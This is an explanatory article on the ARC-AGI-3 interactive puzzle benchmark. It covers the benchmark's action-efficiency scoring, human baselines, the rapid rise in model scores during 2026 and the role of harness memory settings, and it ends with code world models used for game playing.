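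The categories still make sense at the extremes. A PPO policy trained for one maze at one difficulty level is of no use elsewhere, whereas GPT-5 mini can attempt all 37 tasks after reading their descriptions. Between these extremes, the type of system is a poor guide to how general it is, and it is more useful to know how much the system has practised the game and similar ones.

Researchers who train a system themselves can report how many times it played each game. Anyone who tests the model from Creus Castanyer and colleagues on Snake, for example, knows that it has already practiced that game. Outsiders have no such record for a commercial model like GPT-5 mini.

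## How is play scored when no one explains the rules?

People and models start each ARC-AGI-3 game without being told how it works or what counts as winning. They have to find out by acting, and their score depends on how many actions they need. ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026. The organization's small in-house studio made all 135 games by hand.

### A game as the player meets it

The player sees a grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can use four direction keys, use a fifth key whose effect varies, click any cell or undo an action. The player can also restart the level. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. According to ARC Prize, each game lists the actions it accepts, but if clicking is one of them, the player still has to find out which cells respond. The official prompt for models opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal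 is to win." The rest explains only how to reply.

*VISTA* (Han, Hu et al., 2026) describes a public game with black pieces, yellow targets and a line that acts as a mirror. Each piece has a reflection on the other side of the line, and the two move together. If the line is vertical, the reflection moves right when the piece moves left. To finish the level, the player must cover all the yellow targets, but nothing on the screen explains this. The third level adds a horizontal mirror line that the player can move, and lets the player select individual pieces. A player who has just learned to line up the reflections must now also work out where to put the mirror.

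Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, listed 320 mechanisms that players need to finish the 25 public games, or about 13 per game. They also recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played, and analysed 144 successful playthroughs. In the cases they could compare, players correctly recognised a mechanism before it first took effect only 4% of the time. Some early guesses were wrong. In bp35, where gravity can pull the player's piece upwards and a click removes a green support, one person took an object for a teleporting pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it and dropped the idea.

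### Core Knowledge and luck

The designers limit what a game requires to Core Knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and collide, but they can't stop players from using other knowledge. Liu and colleagues found comparisons with things outside the game in 26% of the human playthroughs and in 22% of 119 successful runs by language models with specialised harnesses. One model compared the game lf52 to peg solitaire, and another compared ft09 to Lights Out. A player who knows many puzzles can therefore start with better guesses, even in a new game.

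*ARC-AGI-3* also describes how ARC Prize tested whether players could win by luck. One program made up to a million random moves in each game, and ARC Prize required that it beat no level after the first. A second program mapped the positions in a level by trying every available action from each position it reached, merging routes that led to the same position. It used this map to calculate, or at least bound, the chance that random play would win. The limit was 1 in 10,000. The chance is 1 in 355 on the first level of ls20, far above the limit, but the designers accept occasional lucky wins on opening levels because those levels serve as tutorials.

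These checks cover only completely random play. A level can pass them and still be solved by a search that avoids useless moves, like the one StochasticGoose used in the preview contest.

### What does "humans solve 100%" mean?

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in a San Francisco testing centre. A separate ARC Prize account gives 458 participants. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two completed every level. Games that failed went back to their developers for revision. Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Testers asked them to stop after 20 minutes on a game and cut them off after 30. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

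At launch, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human score means that at least two people finished each game, while the AI score measures how efficiently models played. The Decoder warned that the two are not on the same scale.

A typical person does not finish every game. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games total 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) completed the whole game. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, compared with two of the 14 who tried bp35. The private games are harder, so their completion rate is probably lower.

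People who don't finish a game still get credit for the levels they complete, so the human average would be above 42% if people played efficiently, but still well below 100%. For five public games, the published data cover all ten participants in each. If they had played every level they completed with perfect efficiency, their average score under the benchmark's formula would still have been only about 67%. The forum user momom2, using the report's graphs and help from Claude, roughly estimated the human average at between 40% and 80%.

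Participants also got some practice with the format, since they played about nine games per session, all with the same kind of grid and controls. By the last game, they had a good idea of what such games were like, though each game was still new.

### From actions to a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they took, and uses the median as the human baseline. If the number of people is even, the baseline is the slower of the middle two. With h for the baseline and a for the agent's number of actions, the score for a completed level is

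S = min( 1.15, (h / a)² )

and a level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. The game score is a weighted average in which each level's weight is its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first:

game score = min( Σ l · S(l), sum of l over completed levels ) / sum of l over all levels

The final score is the average over all games. Suppose an agent plays a game with five levels and gets stuck on the last one.

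| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.25 and the weights to 15, so the agent gets 6.25/15, or about 42%. With four of the five levels completed, it could not have scored more than 10/15, or 67%, however well it played. (The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* also assumes five levels, although the same report requires at least six and the public games have between six and ten.)

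Scoring each level separately keeps long levels from outweighing short ones. In vc33, people need fewer than five actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth. If ARC Prize added up the actions for the whole game, wasting five on the sixth level would lower the score as much as doubling the count on the first.

The baseline is least reliable for a game's final level, which carries the most weight, because only people who completed a level count towards its baseline and few get that far. The final level of sp80 carries 29% of that game's score, but only two people finished it, so the slower of the two sets the standard for every model.

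### Rules that changed after launch

ARC Prize changed its scoring formula shortly before and after launch. According to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit*, squaring and level weights became part of the official scoring on 9 March 2026, 16 days before launch. At launch, the baseline was the second-best human player and no level could score more than 1. On 14 April, according to the *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline became the median player, the maximum rose to 1.15, and 15 public games received new versions. The changelog listed no further scoring change by late November.

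ARC Prize gave two reasons for the April changes. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, and comparing players with the second-best person penalized this heavily. Also, under the old maximum, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one couldn't reach 100%. ARC Prize estimated the net effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. The effect on a stronger player can be much larger. If the second-best person took 20 actions on a level and the median person took 30, an agent that took 40 would have scored 25% on it before the change and 56% after.

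Scores from before and after the change are therefore not comparable. *OPINE-World* (2026) excludes two public scorecards from other systems from its main comparison because they used the old maximum and older versions of 15 games.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives two different values for the new maximum level score. Its text gives 115%, but its formula limits the ratio h/a to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132%. The 115% figure is correct. It matches ARC Prize's current rules, and *OPINE-World* reproduced 1,296 level scores from the scorecards by applying the maximum in force for each. An agent reaches 115% by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and saving more actions doesn't raise the score further.

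The difference affects how far good levels can make up for a bad one. Suppose an agent earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game. Under the actual rule, it can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. Under the printed formula, it could use 68% more. Neither version lets an agent make up for a level it never finishes, as *Witness* (2026) notes when using the same score for another set of puzzles.

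### What an action count leaves out

Few measures of effort apply to both people and computers, but the number of actions does, because both have to act to learn how a game works. Counting actions also penalises blind search, which is otherwise an effective way to win. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that taking fewer actions also means less exposure to danger. The count resembles the efficiency measure of Tsividis and colleagues, whose paper ARC Prize credits as the inspiration for its early scoring.

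Actions in failed attempts count too. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that restarting a level counts as an action, and that a player can't return to a completed level to improve on it. Exploring therefore always uses actions, as it did for the people in the baseline.

Thinking doesn't lower the score, so a model can reason at length, or write a simulator and search through a million positions, before it presses a key. Spending doesn't affect the score either. ARC Prize spent $26,098, or about $475 per game, to test GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with its standard harness. It paid people roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize plots cost next to score on its leaderboard.

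They can't do the same for prior training. This gap is larger because Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for a system's starting knowledge, but RHAE measures only its experience within the game.

The action count has also been less informative than its designers hoped. Before launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. That is still true of brute-force search, but the leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. When such a model scores low on a game, it is mostly because it failed to finish.

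RHAE also cannot measure how far a model surpasses people, because no game score can exceed 100%. With the harness built by Han and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.0 finished the public games in 7,302 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. It scored 100%, and would have scored the same with more than twice as many actions.

### Squaring and the cut-off

ARC Prize thinks an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person shouldn't get half marks, so it squares the ratio of human to agent actions, and the agent gets a quarter. momom2 objects that squaring punishes below-human play for no good reason and that, combined with the extra weight on hard levels, it makes the score informative only near human performance.

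The objection has some force. An agent that finishes all six levels of a game with four times the baseline number of actions on each scores about 6%. An agent that matches the baseline on the first two levels but never gets past the third scores 14%, although the first agent evidently learned much more about the game. Without squaring, the first agent would score 25% and the second would still score 14%. A very low RHAE could therefore mean that a model finished almost no levels or that it finished many slowly, and a tester has to report the number of completed levels to show which.

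To save money, ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since finishing that late would earn less than 4% of the credit for the level. But the levels come in a fixed order, so an agent stopped on one level cannot play the later ones, which carry more weight. In the five-level game above, an agent that needs 51 actions on the first level and then matches the baseline on the other four would score 94% without the cut-off and 0% with it.

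Such extreme cases are probably rare. Han and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, first with the official limits and then with more time and up to 2,000 actions per game. Its score rose from 47.3 to 51.7. They loosened both limits at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra actions.

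## Why did ARC-AGI-3 scores rise so fast in 2026?

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 0.5%. By November, one had scored 100%. These scores come from the 55 semi-private games. Since September, ARC Prize has reported scores for two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long.

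| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.37% | — |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | — |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
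| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported launch scores of 0% to 0.37%. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a record of only 1.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored five times as much in early July, and Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled Sol's score about two weeks later. In July, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* predicted that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend continued, and they did so in less than two months.

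The late-2026 figures need some care because ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. It lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports 81.2% for Fable 5.2 with the standard harness, the highest so far under those conditions, so the 97.7% is presumably an adapter score. Faisal also gives both standard-harness and adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

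Many people, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase in about eight weeks.

Scores rose so fast partly because the scoring formula squares a player's efficiency and gives later levels more weight, so a steady improvement in play can look like a sudden jump. In a six-level game, a model that completes only the first three levels, using twice the baseline number of actions, scores about 7%. A later model that completes all six at the baseline scores 100%, about 14 times as high.

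ARC Prize also revised the test's scoring in April and had changed its prompt by June after noticing that GPT and Gemini models responded to the original prompt differently from other models. Neither change is likely to explain much of the rise.

Many models did not share in the rise. In October and November, ARC Prize listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%, Inkling 2 Small at 2.6% and Muse Spark Open at 0.4%. DeepSeek's model solved 78.1% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 92.5% of them when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at inferring rules from worked examples evidently didn't carry over automatically to games where the player has to produce its own examples.

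### What went wrong in the early games

In the spring, ARC Prize tried to find out why GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the team's study of 160 replays that showed the models' reasoning next to their moves. The team wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so the team ran it again in a mode that produced fuller descriptions, and it may have played somewhat differently in that mode.

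The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player recreates a target picture by turning a container and then dipping it in paint. By step 4, Opus 4.7 knew which action rotated the container, and by step 6 it had seen another action pour the paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and scored 0%. In cn04, it found the right way to rotate and place a shape by step 23, but then pursued the wrong goal of making whole shapes overlap. By step 60, it was tracking meaningless signs of progress.

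Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Boulder Dash. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes GPT-5.5's reasoning about ls20, a game about key combinations: "it could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle." The model then used its actions to test rules that the game didn't have.

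Successful human players also made comparisons with other games, so such comparisons are not harmful in themselves. One of these players saw a Mario pipe in bp35 but soon dropped the idea. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were much worse at abandoning their comparisons.

An early success sometimes made a game's rules harder to learn. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions with the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but the model clicked on each target to "fill" it and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game. Testers who look only at scores can therefore miss that a player completed a level without understanding the rules.

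Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but often didn't act on it. In ar25, a game where pieces move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 correctly described the mirroring but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize describes GPT-5.5's problem as a failure to compress what it had seen into a usable theory. ARC Prize illustrates each kind of failure with a few games but doesn't report how often each occurred, so its analysis can't show how many of the lost points each accounts for.

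### How later models played

Using a rule was often harder than finding it. On a level with mirrored movement, Opus 4.8 had the rule by the fifth frame and finished in 24 actions, according to ARC Prize. Opus 4.7 also recognised the mirroring almost at once but needed 136 actions, so the newer model was much better at using what it had found.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out formulas for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before. Such a formula saves a lot of moves because the player can calculate where a piece should go instead of moving it and watching what happens. If a vertical mirror stands at column m, a piece at column x has its reflection at 2m − x. With the mirror at column 30, a piece at column 22 has its reflection at column 38. To put the reflection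 on a target at column 41, the player moves the piece three steps left, to column 19.

GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand that it invented as it played. In s5i5, the player clicks on controls that lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize reproduces one of the model's plans for this game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists three changes to the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10 in their planned order. Another note gives the coordinates of the control for each operation. In another game, wa30, the model wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records that its character was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

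Notes like these connect each control to its effect and each effect to a goal, which Opus 4.7 failed to do in cd82. They are also short, so carrying them from one move to the next takes few tokens. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found that GPT-6 Astra's were more precise and held more information for their length.

With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline excludes everyone who got stuck on the level. ARC Prize concludes that the model outperformed humans on this measure.

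### Could the models remember what they had learned?

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers a different explanation for the low early scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark's small puzzle games, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which caused the model to lose earlier information.

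After every action, the harness discarded the private reasoning that the model had written before replying. The model could still see its recent moves and the brief notes attached to them, but it had to interpret the game afresh on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each position has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most the last 42 or so positions. The human baseline for the public games averages about 685 actions per game, so even a model that needed no more actions than a human would lose its early discoveries unless it kept repeating them in its notes.

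OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by turning on two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one action to the next. Compaction replaces an overlong history with a summary, whereas the official harness cuts off the oldest part. With both settings on, the model produced a sixth as much text. It thought for less time before each action because it no longer had to start its reasoning again. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

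This makes the cause of the earlier failures somewhat less clear. GPT-5.5 described the mirror rule in ar25 and then went back to guessing which game it was playing. Poor reasoning could explain that, but so could losing its earlier reasoning after every move. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for ka59, where Opus 4.7 misunderstood what a click did and kept that misunderstanding.

OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra later showed an even larger effect. ARC Prize ran the model on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before replying.

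| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
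| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At every level of effort, the adapter raised the score by at least 35 points and lowered the cost. On games the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Across all runs, the adapter was about 3.7 times as fast.

With the standard harness, more thinking generally helped a lot. With the adapter, it made almost no difference, and the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. One likely reason is that under the standard harness, the model spent much of its thinking working out again what it had already known. The bottom row also suggests that the history matters as much as the private reasoning. A model that does little private reasoning has little to preserve, so most of its gain there presumably came from how the adapter handles earlier moves and replies.

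ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. The differences within the adapter column are small enough to be chance, and chance may also have contributed to the odd dip at low effort with the standard harness. The same policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but every run in the table exceeded that. GPT-5.5's run had cost about $10,000. If the cap stopped some earlier runs before the games were over, it also lowered their scores.

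### Which harness is fair?

People taking the test remember their reasoning from one key press to the next, so in that respect the provider adapter gives a model conditions closer to those of the people it is compared with. These conditions also resemble customers' use of the models, since OpenAI turns on both settings in its own products.

ARC Prize kept the harness minimal partly because researchers can write so much help into the software around a model that the score reflects their own understanding of the games. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it had a hand-made harness for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A shared minimal interface also makes it easier to compare models from different companies. In addition, ARC Prize can read the model's notes under the standard harness, but not the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

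The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied to OpenAI by ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but thought this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

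The claim in that headline doesn't hold up, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize said in June that it had designed the public games to be easier, but it says in its current testing policy that they are harder. The scores fit the first description better. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, while Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% and about 1.5%. OpenAI's result is therefore strong evidence that memory helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but weak evidence that it played better than Opus 5.

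In the same study, OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, much lower than the "over 90%" that Alberto gives for people. If OpenAI is right, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored fairly close to an average tester once it had access to its earlier reasoning.

### Did the models reason better?

Memory can't account for the whole rise, because scores also rose with the minimal standard harness, which doesn't include the adapter. The best score with that harness went from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 81.2% for Fable 5.2 in November.

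The gain can't be divided cleanly between the new model and the adapter, because each one's share depends on which change comes first. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra under the standard harness adds 55 points, and then switching GPT-6 Astra to the adapter adds another 37. OpenAI's settings added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, so if that switch had come first, the better model would have accounted for the rest. The causes also overlap, because good reasoning produces compact notes, and these are the model's main form of memory under the standard harness.

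Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July by completing five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize attributes this to strong logical reasoning (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The Decoder reports that Opus 5 played four of the five games at or above human efficiency. Its score of 30.2% may understate what it could do, because ARC Prize had time to test it only at high effort, one step below the maximum.

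The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from reading what the models wrote. Better players kept better notes, but the notes could be a result of understanding the game as much as a cause. A tester could check by telling an older model to keep notes in the same style, or by stopping a newer one from writing equations, and measuring how much the score changed.

GPT-6 Astra's results also suggest that longer reasoning was not the only cause of the improvement. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, the model scored 96.7% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum effort and with similar help from OpenAI's settings, scored 38.3% on the public ones. The two sets of games differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. Something in the newer model's training made it much better at these games even without reasoning.

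That change could be quite general. GPT-6 Astra also won the most chips in the poker-like games of Shadarevian and colleagues, and its one episode of the exploration game Craftax went far better than GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's team sees a connection with the year's results in mathematics, such as the proofs concerning the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. The team thinks both kinds of work depend on setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. The mathematical results show that models improved at more than grid games in the same months, but not that this is why the game scores rose. GPT-5.6 Sol solved an open problem in graph theory while still failing most of the games.

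### Did developers train on similar puzzles?

Claude Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after it could study ARC-AGI-3's format and public games, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has not explained the gain. Developers could have paid people to record their reasoning on similar puzzles, including failed attempts and how they recovered from them. They could also have used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploring and discovering rules. Neither method would require access to the test's private games.

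Testing the same models on other puzzles that developers have had less reason to train them on can help reveal targeted training. Guanghan Ning maintains Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. If Opus 5 had become much better at unfamiliar games in general, it should have outscored the other models on Witness too. It scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, though it had beaten Anthropic's Fable-class models by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored 20 times as high as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but its gain on Witness was far smaller.

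Two of the Witness games are more informative than the average. One uses common puzzle mechanics, and Opus 5 stated its hidden rules before making a move. Reasoning alone couldn't have revealed those rules without evidence, so the model must have relied on what such puzzles are usually like. The other game combines its rules in a less familiar way, and Opus 5 scored lower on it than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from the genre, although the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

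Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. A puzzle built from common mechanics may not test novelty, and one bad result on an unusual game may be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Kamradt's point about single games is fair, and judging how broad the gain was would require detailed results from many more unfamiliar games.

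Ning later clarified that Opus 5 improved across Witness as a whole, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. He expects developers to train for ARC-AGI-3 first because it is the best-known benchmark for interactive reasoning. Models may then learn to handle a wider range of cases as researchers add harder and stranger ones. Ning compares this with programming, where models first saturated small benchmarks such as HumanEval, then did well in regularly updated contests, and now work as coding agents.

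The Witness results suggest that Opus 5's score rose partly through general improvement but more through gains specific to games like ARC-AGI-3's. They are weaker evidence about GPT-6 Astra, whose score rose much further. GPT-6 Astra's low action count doesn't settle the question either, because a player can finish a level in half the usual number of moves by reasoning well from a little evidence or by already having a good idea of which mechanics to expect. Running GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the stranger Witness games with the same memory settings would be a useful next test.

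Leaked games may also have raised scores, though this is now harder to check. ARC Prize tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores because a narrowing gap can be a sign that models have had some exposure to the semi-private games. But when a model scores close to 100% on both sets, the gap will be small whether or not any games have leaked.

### What ARC Prize concludes

ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's results a "step-function change" in what leading models can do and meaningful progress towards generalisation. It does not claim that the model has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the benchmark, ARC Prize said that scores close to the maximum would not prove AGI.

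ARC Prize designs the ARC-AGI tests to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. If ordinary people can do something that the best models can't, the models are missing some part of general intelligence. But when a model closes the gap on one kind of task, people may still be ahead on others. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed goals and consistent mechanics, whereas real work is often open-ended, and someone first has to decide what is worth doing.

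ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% still falls short of that standard. The foundation has nevertheless turned to tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Faisal reports that it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a player to invent new ideas as well as apply known ones.

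## What does a model gain by writing the game as a program?

A language model that chooses moves directly has to work out what each move would do, and errors build up over several moves, as they did in the tests by Świechowski and colleagues. A model can avoid this by writing the rules as a program, known as a code world model, which a search algorithm then uses to plan. If the program is correct, it is as reliable after a hundred moves as after one, but a mistake in the code causes errors in every plan that relies on the faulty part.

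### From a failed prediction to a plan

Take a game on a row of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. There is a yellow mark in cell 0, a grey block in cell 3 and a green square in cell 4. The player starts in cell 1 and has no instructions. The model guesses that the green square is the goal and that the player can walk anywhere, so it writes:

```
def legal_moves(pos):
    return [m for m in (-1, 1) if 0 <= pos + m <= 4]

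def next_state(pos, move):
    return pos + move

def won(pos):
    return pos == 4
```

A search inside this program finds the shortest plan, three moves to the right. The first move works as predicted and takes the player to cell 2. The program predicts that the second move will lead to cell 3, but the player stays in cell 2. The observed result becomes a test that any later version of the program has to pass.

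The simplest repair is to treat the grey block as a wall. That version passes the test, but a search inside it finds no route to the green square, so if the level can be won, something is missing. The model guesses that the yellow mark is a key. The player's position is then no longer a full description of the game, and the program also has to keep track of the key:

```
def next_state(pos, has_key, move):
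    new = pos + move
    if new == 3 and not has_key:
        return pos, has_key            # the block stops the player
    return new, has_key or new == 0    # cell 0 holds the key
```

This version reproduces both recorded moves, and the search now finds a plan of six moves, two to the left and four to the right. The wall version also reproduces both recorded moves, so the player has to carry out the plan to find out which version is correct.

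The announcement of Schema, a harness for ARC-AGI-3, also raises the choice between patching a rule and changing the description of the state. In the passage that the forum user westurner quotes, Lorentz keeps the aether and patches the laws of physics to accommodate it, while Einstein removes the aether from the description.

### Ten games against Gemini 2.5 Pro

With a board game, the model can usually read the rules first, so it has much less to guess. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of ten two-player games and, for each game, records of five matches between random players. Gemini wrote a Python program for each game to list the legal moves, update the position and detect the end of the game. Every recorded move supplied tests for the program. When the program failed a test, Gemini received the error message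 and wrote a new version, until a version passed every test or Gemini reached its limit of 500 calls.

The researchers also kept older versions of the program, and a selection rule favoured those that passed many tests or had rarely been revised, so one bad revision could not ruin the later ones. During a match, a Monte Carlo tree search ran 1,000 simulations inside the finished program before each move. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, which had the same rules and records and could reason before moving, but chose its moves directly.

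Lehrach and colleagues invented four of the games, which they call "novel" in the sense that no source code for them was on the internet. Two of the four, generalised tic-tac-toe (36 possible moves) and generalised chess (5,555), are variants of famous games. Gemini's training data probably included many programs for the originals that the model could adapt.

The five games without hidden information were easy to program. On average, Gemini needed between two calls (for Connect Four and tic-tac-toe) and 17 (for backgammon). The programs correctly predicted at least 99.9% of 10,000 new moves. The table gives the results of 200 matches per game for the player that used the program.

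| Game | Invented for the study | Won–lost–drawn | Wins because Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | No | 200–0–0 | 200 |
| Connect Four | No | 200–0–0 | 3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | No | 5–0–195 | 0 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | Yes | 182–17–1 | 0 |
| Generalised chess | Yes | 200–0–0 | 189 |

A player forfeited by trying an illegal move or failing to produce a valid one. Neither player received a list of legal moves, whereas gg-bench provides one on every turn. The backgammon and chess results therefore show mainly that Gemini could not reliably find a legal move in those games. The Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe results are much better evidence of stronger play, because almost all of those matches were played to the end.

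Lehrach and colleagues also played their agent against the same search running on the game's real code. The agent lost 185 of 200 backgammon matches in their detailed results, although they report that neither player clearly won in any of the five games. It was competitive in the other four. The backgammon programs were correct on 99.93% of test moves, so perhaps their rare errors came in positions that affected the outcomes.

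### Guessing the hidden cards

Search is harder in a card game because the player doesn't know the full position. Suppose the deck contains a jack, a queen and a king, and the player holds the king. The opponent has the jack or the queen, so the search has to simulate both cases and choose a move that does well on average.

For games like this, Gemini wrote another function that takes what a player has seen and generates a complete history to explain it, including the deal. Lehrach and colleagues test the function by running that history through the game program and checking that the player would have seen the same things. The test can show that a deal is possible, but not how likely it is.

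In the easier version, called open deck, the recorded matches reveal everyone's cards. In the closed-deck version, Gemini gets only one player's view, so it has to write a program for a game whose hidden parts it never sees. The invented histories were less reliable with a closed deck. In Bargaining, where two players divide a set of items, the share of histories that passed on new matches fell from 100% to 67%.

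The agent's results against Gemini did not always match this accuracy. In Quadranto, one of the invented games, the agent won 166 of 200 matches with an open deck and 140 with a closed one. In Hand of war, also invented, it did better with the closed deck, with 95 wins and 67 losses, compared with 68 wins and 118 losses with the open deck. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that Gemini could write a simpler program without the real hidden states to copy. The agent also forfeited 50 of the 118 matches it lost with the open deck.

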